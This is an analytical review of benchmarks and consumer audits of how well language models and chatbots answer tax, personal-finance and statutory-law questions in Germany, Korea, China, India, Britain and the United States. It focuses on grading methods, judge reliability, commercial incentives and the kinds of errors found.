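Wind and colleagues checked GPT-4o's marks against those of three people with a background in tax. Two had worked for DATEV, a German company that provides software to tax advisers and employs some of the paper's authors. The third is an author of the paper and has a degree in economics.

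All three graders marked the same 20 statements but gave identical marks on only three. On average, the highest and lowest marks for a statement were 38 percentage points apart. The intraclass correlation was 0.367, so only a little over a third of the variation in marks reflected differences between the answers, and the rest came from the graders. The sample understates how well they would agree on a whole exam, because the researchers deliberately chose partly correct answers, and graders usually agree on blank ones.

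GPT-4o did fairly well by comparison. On 59 statements, the rank correlation between its marks and the human ones (Kendall's tau) was 0.718. Leaving ties aside, this means that GPT-4o and the humans agreed on which of two statements should get the higher mark in about 86% of all possible pairs.

The comparison with students depends on the level of the models' scores, but tau measures only their order. A judge that added ten points to every mark would get the same tau, so this check supports the ranking of the models more than the level of their scores.

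Anyone can now submit answers to FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *SteuerEx Benchmark* page. The university used to pay for the grading, but it received so many submissions that it ran out of money, and users now pay OpenAI $3 to $10 per submission. GPT-4o still grades the answers, although it is far weaker than the models people are likely to submit today. It is given the solution, which helps, but it may not recognise a correct argument that the solution doesn't contain.

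### Korean courts and the "justifiable reason"

South Korea charges an additional penalty to taxpayers who fail to file or pay properly. Article 48 of the Framework Act on National Taxes exempts those with a "justifiable reason" but doesn't define the phrase, so courts have worked out its meaning case by case. In *Taxation Perspectives from Large Language Models* (2026), Choi, Suh and colleagues turned 100 of these rulings into a benchmark called PLAT. They wrote three items for each ruling: a two-option question (whether the penalty was lawful or unlawful), a four-option question, and an essay question with a rubric. The PLAT repository has all the items in Korean and English.

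A court outcome is a less clear-cut gold answer than an exam solution. An examiner invents the facts and can make sure that the law taught in the course settles the question. In a tax dispute, the authority believed the penalty was lawful and the taxpayer thought it worth contesting in court. Competent lawyers could have disagreed until the judge decided, and a higher court might have decided differently. A model can therefore be marked wrong for a reasonable legal opinion that favours the losing party, or marked right when it names the winning side for a bad reason.

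Korea's legal system is based on codes, but lower courts usually follow higher ones, above all the Supreme Court. Once a high court has accepted an excuse, the next taxpayer with the same excuse has a much better case. The gold answer is therefore partly a prediction of what a court would do and partly a statement of the law that later courts apply.

Facts taken from a judgment may hint at the result, because the judge writes them down after reaching a decision and may dwell on those that support it. For an earlier version of their paper, which had 50 questions, Choi, Suh and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o1 to extract the facts and both sides' claims from the judgments. Two tax professionals among the authors then spent 30 to 40 minutes on each case, checking among other things that the text didn't give away the result. They could remove an explicit statement of the outcome fairly easily,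 but a one-sided selection of facts is harder to correct.

That version has 25 cases in which the court accepted the taxpayer's excuse and 25 in which it didn't. A model could also answer that it was uncertain. The main score was F1, which combines the share of cases that the model decided with its accuracy on those cases:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{accuracy} \times \text{share decided}}{\text{accuracy} + \text{share decided}}$$

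This score makes the models look better than they were. With two equally common outcomes, tossing a coin in every case gives an accuracy of 50% and a share of 100%, for an F1 of 0.67. The following table adds the coin toss to the results.

| | Share decided | Accuracy when decided | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 71% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 59% | 0.72 |
| o1 | 74% | 61% | 0.67 |
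| Coin toss | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| o1-mini | 88% | 49% | 0.63 |
| Exaone 3.5 | 55% | 69% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 42% | 79% | 0.55 |

GPT-4o came second, but an accuracy of 59% on 50 questions is hard to distinguish from chance. Qwen2.5 came last because it gave no decision in more than half of the cases. It had the highest accuracy of any model on the cases it did decide, so a taxpayer considering going to court might well prefer it.

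The models got the standard rules right: ignorance of the law is no excuse, a taxpayer remains responsible for an accountant's mistakes, and conflicting views between the tax office and the national audit board can be an excuse. They had more trouble with cases in which the tax office had misled the taxpayer, where the taxpayer's own responsibility conflicts with the principle that people may rely on what an authority tells them. They also tended to apply rules strictly where the judges had considered what the particular taxpayer could reasonably have done.

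Choi and colleagues then let GPT-4o search other penalty rulings, excluding the one behind the question, and its F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.78. It reached 0.83 when the model could choose its own searches and reason about the results. Three copies of the model playing the taxpayer, the tax authority and the judge also reached 0.83. For a model that decided every case, an F1 of 0.83 would correspond to an accuracy of about 71%. Combining the searches with the three roles returned the score to 0.72, which the researchers could not yet explain.

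The researchers report that the help raised scores on 29 hard cases and lowered them on 21 easy ones. With free searching, for example, scores rose from 0.56 to 0.88 on the hard cases and fell from 0.90 to 0.76 on the easy ones. Some of this probably comes from how the researchers sorted the cases, which they did after seeing which ones the models had got right and wrong. Scores on cases chosen partly because models failed them will tend to rise on a second attempt even without help, and scores on cases chosen for success will tend to fall.

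Guessing gets half of the two-option questions right but only a quarter of the four-option ones, so equal scores on the two sets would not mean equal ability. Essays show where an answer goes wrong. Law students learn to state the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion. Choi and colleagues found that models, even o3, a reasoning model from 2025, struggled mostly with the last two steps. Multiple-choice questions hide this weakness because the model never has to write out how the rule applies to the facts.

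### Chinese tax practice

*TaxPraBen* is broader than either of these tests. Its 14 datasets contain about 7,300 items drawn from exam guidebooks, tax planning casebooks, notices of the State Administration of Taxation, criminal judgments and a message board where the public asks tax officials questions. Most tasks test whether a model can apply the rules, and the rest test whether it can recite a provision or understand a text.

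In one planning task, a company plans a large repair. If the work counts as a major overhaul, the company has to spread the cost over several years. The reference answer is to postpone part of the work so that it counts as an ordinary repair, which the company can deduct at once. The deduction for the year then rises from 68 to 3,100 (apparently in units of 10,000 yuan). At China's corporate tax rate of 25%, the extra deduction of 3,032 saves 758 in tax, which cuts the bill from 1,483 to 725.

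A program scores the two parts of this answer separately. The figures must match exactly. It scores the written strategy with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by similarity of meaning. Six of the 14 datasets rely entirely on similarity scores of this kind, and the planning and inspection tasks rely on them in part. Similarity is a poor measure of legal correctness because two nearly identical sentences can give opposite answers, such as "the company can deduct the repair this year" and "the company cannot deduct the repair this year."

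ChatGPT helped create ten of the 14 datasets, for instance by summarising articles or drafting questions and answers, which people then checked. An older version, ChatGPT-3.5, tidied up the tested models' answers before scoring. ChatGPT was also one of the 19 models tested and finished among the top three. Its ranking may be inflated, because a similarity score favours a model that writes like the author of the reference answers.

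The other two at the top were ERNIE-3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Grok 3, from the American company xAI. Chinese models did better on tasks that depend on Chinese tax terms and policies, and Qwen2.5 generally beat models trained on many languages. But Qwen2.5 did badly on SteuerEx, where Gemma 3 27B beat a 72-billion-parameter version of it. The most likely reason for the difference is knowledge of local terminology, but this is hard to prove because the two tests differ in so many other ways.

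YaYi2, a Chinese model whose training included some tax data, improved only a little. The researchers suggest that the data covered too few topics or didn't fit the tasks. SteuerLLM's ten-point gain supports that explanation, because Wind and colleagues built its training questions from the same kind of exam they used to test it. Training on tax texts in general may help much less than training on questions like those in the test.

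All 19 models did poorly on the reasoning tasks, which require calculation. Giving them a worked example first did not reliably help, because they tended to copy it too closely.

### Indian tax law and a publisher with a product to sell

The Indian test comes from the tax publisher Taxmann and the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur. *LLM Evaluations for Bharat Tax Laws (‘LE-BTL’)*, by Jain, Wadhwa and colleagues, compared 12 models on more than 100 questions about income tax, the goods and services tax (GST), foreign-exchange law and accounting standards. Chartered accountants and tax consultants wrote the reference answers. Taxmann sells Taxmann.AI, an AI research product that competes with general chatbots for professional users, so it gains if those chatbots look unreliable.

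GPT-4o marked each answer from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including finding the issue, applying the law and justifying the conclusion. In its summary, Taxmann (2026) sorts the models into three groups. OpenAI's o3 and o3 Pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50%. DeepSeek V3, o4-mini and, more surprisingly, GPT-5 scored between 30% and 50%. Grok 3 and GPT-4o scored below 30%. The highest score in any subject was about 73%, for direct taxes such as income tax. Scores on foreign-exchange law and accounting standards were mostly between 40% and 60%.

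As in Korea, models were better at finding the issue and the rule than at applying the rule to the facts. Oddly, they also often scored higher on complex questions than on simple ones. Taxmann suggests that developers may have trained the models too heavily on difficult reasoning. A simpler explanation is the marking scheme. An answer gets a 5 only if it discusses counterarguments and caveats and quotes the statute word for word, while one that needs only minor edits before use gets a 3. Somebody who asks a simple question usually wants a short reply, which can hardly get full marks under these rules. This could also explain why GPT-5, which was criticised for reasoning that lacked detail, did worse than the older o3.

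The judge had the reference answers. Although it was itself in the lowest group, its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.97 with that of human experts. Errors on single answers largely cancel out when a ranking rests on a hundred questions, so this correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Wind and colleagues set GPT-4o a harder task by comparing marks statement by statement. Taxmann reports that its judge had the usual preference for longer answers, was more lenient than the experts and failed to notice invented court decisions. The last fault is serious because an invented precedent could raise an answer's score for justification.

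Indian law also makes it hard to keep the gold answers correct. Jain and colleagues report that a tax dispute typically takes 15 to 20 years to reach a final decision, and that about 538,000 appeals were pending at the first level alone in April 2025. High Courts in different states may read the same provision differently, so an answer can be right in Mumbai but wrong in Chennai. The income tax questions rely on the Income Tax Act of 1961, which a new act replaced on April 1, 2026. The old section numbers are still right for income from earlier years, but a model that cites them for income earned today is applying outdated law, and the benchmark's answer key would mark it correct.

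### Why the scores cannot be ranked by country

The four tests give marks for different things.

| Test | Source of the gold answer | What earns marks | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteuerEx | Examiners' solutions | Each required legal statement, with its citation | GPT-4o |
| PLAT, two-way questions | Court rulings | Naming the side that won | Exact match |
| TaxPraBen | Guidebooks, official texts and casebooks, partly reworked by ChatGPT | Wording close to the reference, or the right option or figure | Formulas |
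| LE-BTL | Accountants and tax consultants | A full argument with caveats and quotations | GPT-4o |

GPT-4o was right in 59% of the Korean cases it decided and scored below 30% on the Indian test, but these scores can't be compared directly. It could have reached 50% on the Korean test by guessing, while the Indian test could take marks off a correct answer for not quoting the statute. Its Indian score would probably have been much higher if the researchers had asked only which side won a series of penalty cases.

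Difficulty also varies for reasons unrelated to the law. German students averaged below 60% in most areas of SteuerEx, so the exams are hard for people too. The Korean and Indian tests have no published human scores for comparison. A fair comparison between countries would need the same facts and marking rules.

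## Audits of the tax and money advice the public receives in Britain and the United States

Most people who ask a chatbot about money leave out facts that an exam question would include, get others wrong, and often use a free version. Consumer groups, companies and government auditors have therefore tested the advice these people would get.

### Testing the product instead of the model

A benchmark usually sends carefully drafted questions to a model under settings the researchers choose. An audit puts everyday questions to the product itself, such as the free version of ChatGPT or the AI summary above Google's search results. Whether the answer draws on a web search depends on the company's default settings. Google's summaries do, but Laughlin notes in *Can you trust AI?*, an article for the British consumer group Which?, that chatbots often leave search off until the user selects it. Web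 search can make a large difference, as it did for some models in the tests on US tax returns.

Auditors also grade advice by what would happen to somebody who followed it. When Which? asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity discussed the free government tool but also linked to companies that charge high fees to do the same job. Such an answer can be bad advice even if everything it says about tax is true.

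Audits are hard to repeat because companies keep changing their products. Josh Wilson, who ran a later test for Which?, told Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that the results were only a snapshot. He defends the test by arguing that if researchers can get a harmful answer, so can anyone else, and that even one bad answer in twenty would affect a great many people. This is a good reason to take the errors seriously, but it isn't evidence of how common they are.

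### Saturn's 57%

The British financial technology firm Saturn tried to measure how common inaccurate financial advice from language models is. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. According to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026), Saturn asked each model every question five times to check consistency, for a total of 10,890 answers. The models failed 57% of the time on average, a figure that excludes one retired model.

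The fullest accounts of the results are Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) and Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*. The table combines their figures.

| | Failed, all questions | Failed, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), the best model | 39% | 67% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Luna | 58% | – |
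| Grok 4.5 | 59% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst model | 82% | 99% |
| Average of paid models | 49% | – |
| Average of free models | 63% | 93% |
| Average of all 17 | 57% | 88% |

Hard questions were scenarios with several parts, in which tax rules interacted and the answer needed precise figures. The models failed 46% of even the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation.

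The headline figure depends partly on which models Saturn chose. The averages for free and paid models imply that about ten of the 17 were free, and testing more paid models would have produced a lower figure. For users of free chatbots, 63% is the more relevant figure.

Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers, who benefit if the public distrusts general chatbots. Randall reports that its customers are more than 750 firms with 6,500 advisers. In July, Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) reported that the company would launch a new product for advice firms in September, the month it released the study. Saturn's chief executive, Amal Jolly, used the findings to call for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, to regulate AI.

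The details of the marking matter more because Saturn has a commercial interest, though that interest doesn't make the figures wrong. In its public summary, Saturn attributes the testing to its "domain team" but doesn't say whether people or a model graded the answers, or whether the tested models could search the web. Saturn provides the full report to people who give their contact details.

### Wrong answers and incomplete answers

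Saturn used an all-pass rule, under which an answer failed if it lacked any of the figures, rules, warnings or deadlines listed for that question. This rule gets much harsher as the list gets longer. If a model gets each point right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass 44% of the time on a question with five points and 12% of the time on one with thirteen. Saturn's pass rates happen to be close to these, at 43% for all questions and 12% for hard ones. The steep drop on hard questions may therefore come partly from longer lists. The rule also favours long answers, which have more chances to include everything.

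Randall reports what share of the failures fell into four categories. Multiplying these shares by 57% gives the share of all answers.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way that no other category covers | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Gave out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
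| Everything else | 36.1% | 20.6% |

More than half of the failures were omissions. Counting only the other failures lowers the rate from 57% to about 25%, assuming that each failed answer belongs to one category. The true share of answers with a factual mistake could be higher, since an incomplete answer may also contain an error, or lower, since "everything else" may include missing risk warnings as well as wrong calculations. Headline claims that chatbots give "inaccurate" advice 57% of the time overstate what Saturn found.

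MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* reports a smaller British test, in which Investing Insiders, a financial education company, asked AI tools 100 questions. The company judged 56% of the answers correct, 27% misleading and 17% incorrect, so here too plainly incorrect answers made up less than half of the bad ones.

Omissions can still do serious harm. According to Actuarial Post, some models recommended paying off the debts with the highest interest first. This is sensible for somebody who owes money on several credit cards, but somebody who is behind with the rent or council tax risks eviction or a visit from bailiffs by following it, and the answer should have included that warning. Other answers were false. Claude, for example, invented a rule that graduates can stop repaying their student loans if they move abroad.

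### A pension charge of £17,500

Claude Haiku 4.5 made the most expensive error that Actuarial Post describes. It got pension tax rules wrong in a way that could have left a saver with a £17,500 charge from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority. Actuarial Post doesn't give the question, the answer or the rule, so readers can't check the figure.

A charge of this size can arise when payments into a pension exceed an annual limit, although Saturn's case may have involved a different rule. Most people can have up to £60,000 a year paid into their pensions before a tax charge applies. But once somebody has started to draw flexibly on a pension pot, the limit for further payments into such pots is usually £10,000. HMRC taxes anything above the limit as income.

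Suppose a saver who has already drawn on a pension asks how much they can pay in, and a chatbot mentions only the £60,000 limit. The saver pays in £53,750. If all of the excess is taxable at 40%, the charge is

$$0.40 \times (53{,}750 - 10{,}000) = 17{,}500$$

The chatbot's answer would have been right for most people. If the saver had mentioned drawing on the pension, a grader would call the answer wrong because it applied the wrong limit. Otherwise, the grader would call it incomplete because the chatbot left out an exception and failed to ask about it. The saver faces the same charge either way, which is the best argument for Saturn's strict rule. But that argument applies only to omissions that could change what the reader does, and Saturn's published figures don't separate these from trivial ones.

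### Which? and the £25,000 ISA

An individual savings account (ISA) lets people in Britain save or invest without paying tax on the returns. A person can pay up to £20,000 a year into ISAs. In September 2025, Which? asked six AI tools, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?"

This is a false-premise question, so a good answer has to correct the mistake before giving any advice. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot didn't correct it and gave advice that could have led somebody to pay in too much, in breach of HMRC's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and Laughlin reports that Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

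ChatGPT could probably have stated the limit correctly, but it didn't check the question against it. In Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, a writer asked it where to put a £25,000 lump sum, without mentioning an allowance. ChatGPT suggested putting £20,000 into an ISA, which it correctly gave as the annual limit, and the remaining £5,000 into an instant-access account. The two tests may have used different versions of ChatGPT, but they suggest that a model can state a rule correctly and still not check a question against it. Most benchmarks can't detect this weakness because their questions are written to be factually correct.

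Which? asked 40 questions in four groups, covering money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Each group included one question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. The researchers used a British internet address and reset the computer between runs so that earlier questions couldn't influence later answers. Experts, including staff from the organisation's money and legal helplines, rated the 228 responses for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which covers matters such as whether the answer included a clear warning to consult a professional.

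In 2026, Which? ran a narrower test that put 15 common personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools. The criteria were similar, with honesty as a separate one.

| Tool | 2025 test, overall score | 2026 money test, overall score | 2026 money test, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
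| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested |

These are average marks, so a score of 64% doesn't mean 64% of the answers were right. An answer can earn marks for clarity while giving the wrong figure. The lower scores in 2026 aren't evidence that the tools got worse, because the questions were different. Perplexity dropped from first place to joint last, so the ranking isn't very stable. Meta AI came last in 2025 even though it handled the ISA question better than ChatGPT and Copilot.

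In both tests, some errors involved jurisdiction or outdated rules. In 2025, the tools often missed that the rules on legal questions can differ between parts of the United Kingdom. In 2026, some tools gave American information to users who hadn't named their country, and two quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. This is a fair criticism of the ranking, but it doesn't account for the errors. OpenAI replied that its own tests, with search enabled, produced different results from those Which? described. But ChatGPT cited websites in some of the answers Which? criticised, so it evidently had access to search at least some of the time.

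### The IRS chatbot, which is not a language model

In the United States, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined an IRS chatbot and a live chat service in which employees answer taxpayers' messages. Both belong to the part of the IRS that deals with unpaid tax and missing returns. According to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), the chatbot gives preprogrammed responses on fixed topics and doesn't use a language model. IRS officials told the auditors that the technology includes no generative AI. The results therefore don't indicate how accurate ChatGPT or Claude is.

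In March 2025, the auditors followed 206 routes through the chatbot's menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement. Some led to a broken link, and one offered a form without explaining how to fill it in. The auditors also typed 53 terms into the search box. For 44 of them, the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. "Debit Card", for example, returned only the opening menu, and some terms produced computer code. The Spanish version had no search box. The IRS says it has since repaired the links and the inadequate responses.

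TIGTA describes no response that misstated tax law. A scripted chatbot can give an outdated or mistaken answer if one was written into its script, but it can't make up a rule. It typically fails by giving no useful answer, so the user at least knows to look elsewhere. A language model nearly always produces an answer, and Randall notes that the wrong answers in Saturn's study sounded as authoritative as the right ones.

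The auditors were harsher about the data that the IRS used to measure its chat services. Most of the problems concerned live chat:

- The system allows an employee to handle three chats at once, but the records showed one employee handling 603. IRS technical staff think that employees left finished chats open, which distorted the figures for how long a chat takes.
- Employees are supposed to record one outcome for each chat. The reports for 2023 and 2024 contained 635,684 outcomes for 613,056 chats, because some employees recorded several and others recorded none.

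According to these records, 54% of live chats ended without a resolution, but TIGTA could not establish the true number. When the IRS made live chat permanent in June 2025, it had never assessed the accuracy of either service. The automated chatbot asked users whether its information had helped, but IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the replies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites IRS surveys in which 80% of taxpayers found the agency's chatbots unhelpful. Those surveys were presumably separate from the chatbot's own feedback question.

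### What people would do without a chatbot

One reply to these audits is that chatbots do well on the basic questions that many people ask. In the 2026 test by Which?, the tools scored highest on how to pay off debt, how equity release works and how much the state pension is worth. Equity release lets older homeowners take money out of their home while still living in it. All five tools correctly named its two main types and pointed out the risks, and Gemini scored 90 out of 100. Most of the tools also asked for the user's salary and savings before estimating how large a mortgage they could get. Vereckey's article from MIT's business school, *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, makes a similar case about long-term planning. AI advice encourages people to save more, spread their investments and take less risk as they age, though it often adjusts badly to shocks such as losing a job.

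Saturn's models failed nearly half of even the easiest questions, which seems to contradict this. Much of the difference probably comes from the marking. Which? gave credit for whatever an answer got right, while Saturn failed any answer that missed a single item. An explanation of equity release that earned 90 marks from Which? could still have failed Saturn's test.

Another reply is that chatbots should be compared with what people would otherwise do, and few would have seen a professional. PensionBee, a pension provider, cites a 2024 FCA survey in which only 9% of UK consumers had received regulated financial advice in the past year. Saturn itself is aiming for an advice process that costs £800, which is still a lot for somebody in debt. In the United States, WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* reports that the largest group using AI for financial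 advice is people the research firm JD Power calls "overextended", meaning they are slightly over budget and have some debt. Wilson points out that many people used to search the web and might end up on a government or Which? website. Those pages would often have been more reliable than a chatbot's summary, but readers had to find the right one and work out how it applied to them.

Free advice from people can be poor as well. TIGTA (2026) also sent inspectors on 91 unannounced visits to the centres where IRS employees help taxpayers in person. The inspectors got past the front desk and received help on 61 visits, and on 28 of these (46%) the employee gave incorrect guidance on tax law (Bramwell, 2026).

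The inspectors asked one of three questions on each visit. Twenty of the 28 wrong answers were to a question about how a taxpayer could get their own share of a joint refund that might go towards their spouse's old tax debt. They can claim it on Form 8379. The other two questions, about selling a home and about a tax credit for college costs, produced four wrong answers each. If the inspectors asked the three questions about equally often, employees got the first wrong nearly every time and the others about one time in five. The 46% error rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions. The employees had a tool that leads them through the relevant questions to an answer, and IRS rules require them to use it.

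Telephone advice was better but still unreliable. Another TIGTA review found critical shortcomings in 52 of 200 calls during the 2025 filing season, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *New Report on Poor IRS Service Shows Need for the Taxpayer Assistance*.

These numbers measure different things, so they don't show that IRS employees are about as reliable as chatbots. Saturn asked about British money matters and failed answers for omissions, while the 46% counts incorrect answers to three American tax questions. Putting TIGTA's three questions to current chatbots and marking the answers in the same way would give a much better comparison and take little work.

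King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) compares models directly with professional advisers and reports that most of the models recommended safer portfolios. This caution could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years, with little reduction in long-term volatility. But the advisers' fees used up much of their advantage.

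## Research across the statutes of the fifty US states

A fifty-state survey answers one legal question for every state and should cite the provision behind each answer. An employer with staff across the country may need one, as may an official comparing benefit rules. *AI for Statutory Simplification* quotes an estimate that a thorough survey takes about three months by hand. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which publish the research services Lexis and Westlaw, now sell AI tools that they say can produce one in minutes.

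### Fifty statutes with nearly the same wording

Most of the evidence on using language models for this research comes from unemployment insurance, which the states run under a federal scheme. Many state statutes copy the federal one. Under Colorado's law, a person can qualify as an employer by having at least one worker on each of 20 days in a year, each in a different week. The federal act has the same test in almost the same words. A Gemini model gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks, and so wrongly reported a difference between them.

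Similar wording across state statutes makes it easy to cite the wrong state's law. Search software looks for passages that resemble the question, and another state's version of a rule may resemble it just as closely. A provision often doesn't name its state, so nothing in the text shows that it is the wrong one. The mistake is also hard to notice when both statutes have the same content, because the answer is the same.

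Even researchers on this subject seem to have mistaken one state's law for another's. The appendix to the paper by Afane and colleagues reproduces a provision on part-time work and labels it as Colorado's, but the wording and the amendment history printed below it are from Connecticut's statute.

The obvious remedy is to choose the state before searching. Zheng and colleagues did this for their housing questions, so that each search covered between about 11,000 and 156,000 passages from one jurisdiction instead of 1.8 million from all of them. (The same idea works for dates, and Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, limit the search to versions in force on the fact date.)

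### How STARA reads a code

The Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a tool built at Stanford, was designed for surveys. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Is the Law?* that ordinary retrieval handles statutes badly because many subsections are only fragments of sentences. One provision of the US Code includes the fragment "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved", which has no verb and doesn't show who has to do what. The sentence begins several lines earlier and requires the President to send Congress a reorganisation plan within 120 days. The fragment is one item that the plan must cover. The provision also mentions "the Corporation", which another section defines as a federal body that finances development abroad.

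STARA deals with this before anybody asks a question. It splits a code into its smallest numbered units and records where each one belongs in the hierarchy of titles, chapters and sections. It then joins short units and divides long ones to get pieces of about 1,000 words, because the researchers found that pieces under 100 words lacked context and pieces over 2,000 were too complex for the model. Finally, it attaches up to four things to each piece:

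- a heading with the citation and the titles of the chapters and sections above it
- the definitions of any terms that the piece uses, even if they come from a distant section
- the opening words of a sentence that continues in the piece
- any later text that changes its meaning, such as an exception

The user then describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria. A keyword filter cuts the code down to a shortlist, often of several thousand pieces. The model reads each piece, decides whether it meets the criteria, gives its reasons and extracts the fields the user asked for. For a survey of federal crimes, the fields were the prohibited conduct, the severity of the offence and the penalty.

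That survey shows which parts of the design matter. Surani and colleagues ran it four times, adding more help each time, and checked samples of 50 results by hand.

| What the model received | Flagged provisions that really were crimes | Known crimes found | All fields extracted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 58% | 99.0% | 28% |
| Also detailed criteria and examples | 76% | 98.7% | 32% |
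| Also sentence openings and later exceptions | 96% | 98.4% | 70% |
| Also headings, definitions and cross-references | 98% | 99.8% | 76% |

Crimes were easy to find even with plain text, but it was hard to distinguish them from similar provisions, such as civil penalties, and to collect details spread over several subsections of the code. Restoring the missing parts of sentences helped far more than better instructions did. Still, the full system got at least one detail wrong or incomplete in about a quarter of the sampled provisions.

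STARA also found 514 criminal provisions that the best previous survey had missed. Westlaw's survey tool found only 7% of the known crimes and cited 121 provisions that don't exist. General research agents from Google and OpenAI found 14% and 4%. These products gather some relevant documents and summarise them, so they are poorly suited to listing every federal crime. A question about the law of each state is a fairer test, at least for the commercial survey tools.

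### LaborBench and the commercial tools

Hariri and Ho built LaborBench from the US Department of Labor's 2023 comparison of state unemployment laws. The department's attorneys present the law in 86 tables, with a row for each state. The researchers turned the column headings into question templates and the entries into reference answers, which gave about 3,700 questions. Afane and colleagues used 1,647 yes/no questions of 40 types to compare STARA with the survey tools in Westlaw and Lexis+ AI.

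Accuracy alone doesn't show how differently the tools fail, so the table also gives precision (the share of a tool's yes answers that were right) and recall (the share of true yes answers that it found).

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |

STARA's 181 wrong yes answers, combined with its precision and recall, imply that only about 40% of the department's answers were yes, and Westlaw's figures imply the same. A program that answered no to every question would therefore have scored about 60%, slightly more than Westlaw's tool. This makes the commercial scores worse than they look against the baseline given by Afane and colleagues, who report that answering yes to every question would be right half the time.

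Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often. One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. For Alaska the correct answer is no, but the tool answered yes and cited four provisions. One allowed deductions for child support, but none allowed them for overpaid food stamps. A lawyer would have to read all four to find that they don't support the answer.

According to the tool, Tennessee employers could lower their tax rate with voluntary payments made within 120 days of the start of the year. Afane and colleagues found nothing like this in the statute the tool cited and call the details fabricated. However, federal law does set a 120-day limit for such payments in states that allow them. This may therefore be a case of jurisdiction confusion, in which the tool presented a federal condition as a Tennessee rule.

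Lexis+ AI had the opposite weakness and missed most of the states that had a given rule, partly because each request covered all fifty states. When the researchers repeated 24 questions for three states at a time, half of the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A lawyer who needs only a few states may therefore get much better results than the table suggests.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to Westlaw, whose tool accepts only 300 characters, while the other two received long explanations of the legal terms, over 1,500 characters in the case of farm labour. Real customers face the same limit, though. According to the paper, all systems got identical questions, but one of its printed examples pairs a question about alcohol and drugs with a Westlaw question about former employers. This could be a mistake in the appendix.

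STARA's lead over ordinary retrieval is smaller than it appears in the table. Afane and colleagues describe the 66% as the best earlier result, but it matches the average over all the models and search methods that Hariri and Ho tried, and the most accurate combination reached 72%. All five models date from 2024, and most were small, cheap versions such as GPT-4o mini, so a current model with ordinary retrieval might well do better.

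How much retrieval helped also depended on the state. It raised F1, a score combining precision and recall, by 0.30 for Idaho but only 0.05 for California. The gain tended to be smaller in states with more people, possibly because the training data contain more about their law, so models benefit less from looking it up. Hariri and Ho tested 2,970 other features of the states and found none that reliably predicted the gain.

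### Errors in the official answers

Afane and colleagues found that 135 of STARA's 181 apparent false positives were correct answers missing from the department's survey. STARA had misread the law in another 44 and cited another state's provision in the last two. Counting the 135 answers as correct raised its accuracy from 83% to 92% and its precision from 76% to 94%.

Many of the omissions concerned people who had been overpaid benefits and might not have to repay them. For California, the department listed financial hardship as the only ground for a waiver, but the state's code also excuses people who were not at fault if recovering the money would be "against equity and good conscience". Somebody who trusted the official table might repay money they could have kept. Michigan had the most omissions, with nine in its 31 questions, while Arizona and Kentucky had none.

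Some of the corrections are debatable. The department listed ten states that let people start a business while drawing unemployment benefits, and STARA found five more. Two of those had active programmes. California and Washington only had laws that would permit one, though the department's own method counts such laws. Minnesota had a scheme under another name that the researchers judged equivalent. The paper reports no reply from the department, and some of its authors had helped build STARA.

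Afane and colleagues looked for mistakes only where STARA and the department disagreed, so their corrections could hardly lower STARA's accuracy score. If both had overlooked a provision, the answer still counts as right. The review would also have missed cases where STARA gave the right answer but cited the wrong state's statute, so there may be more than two such errors.

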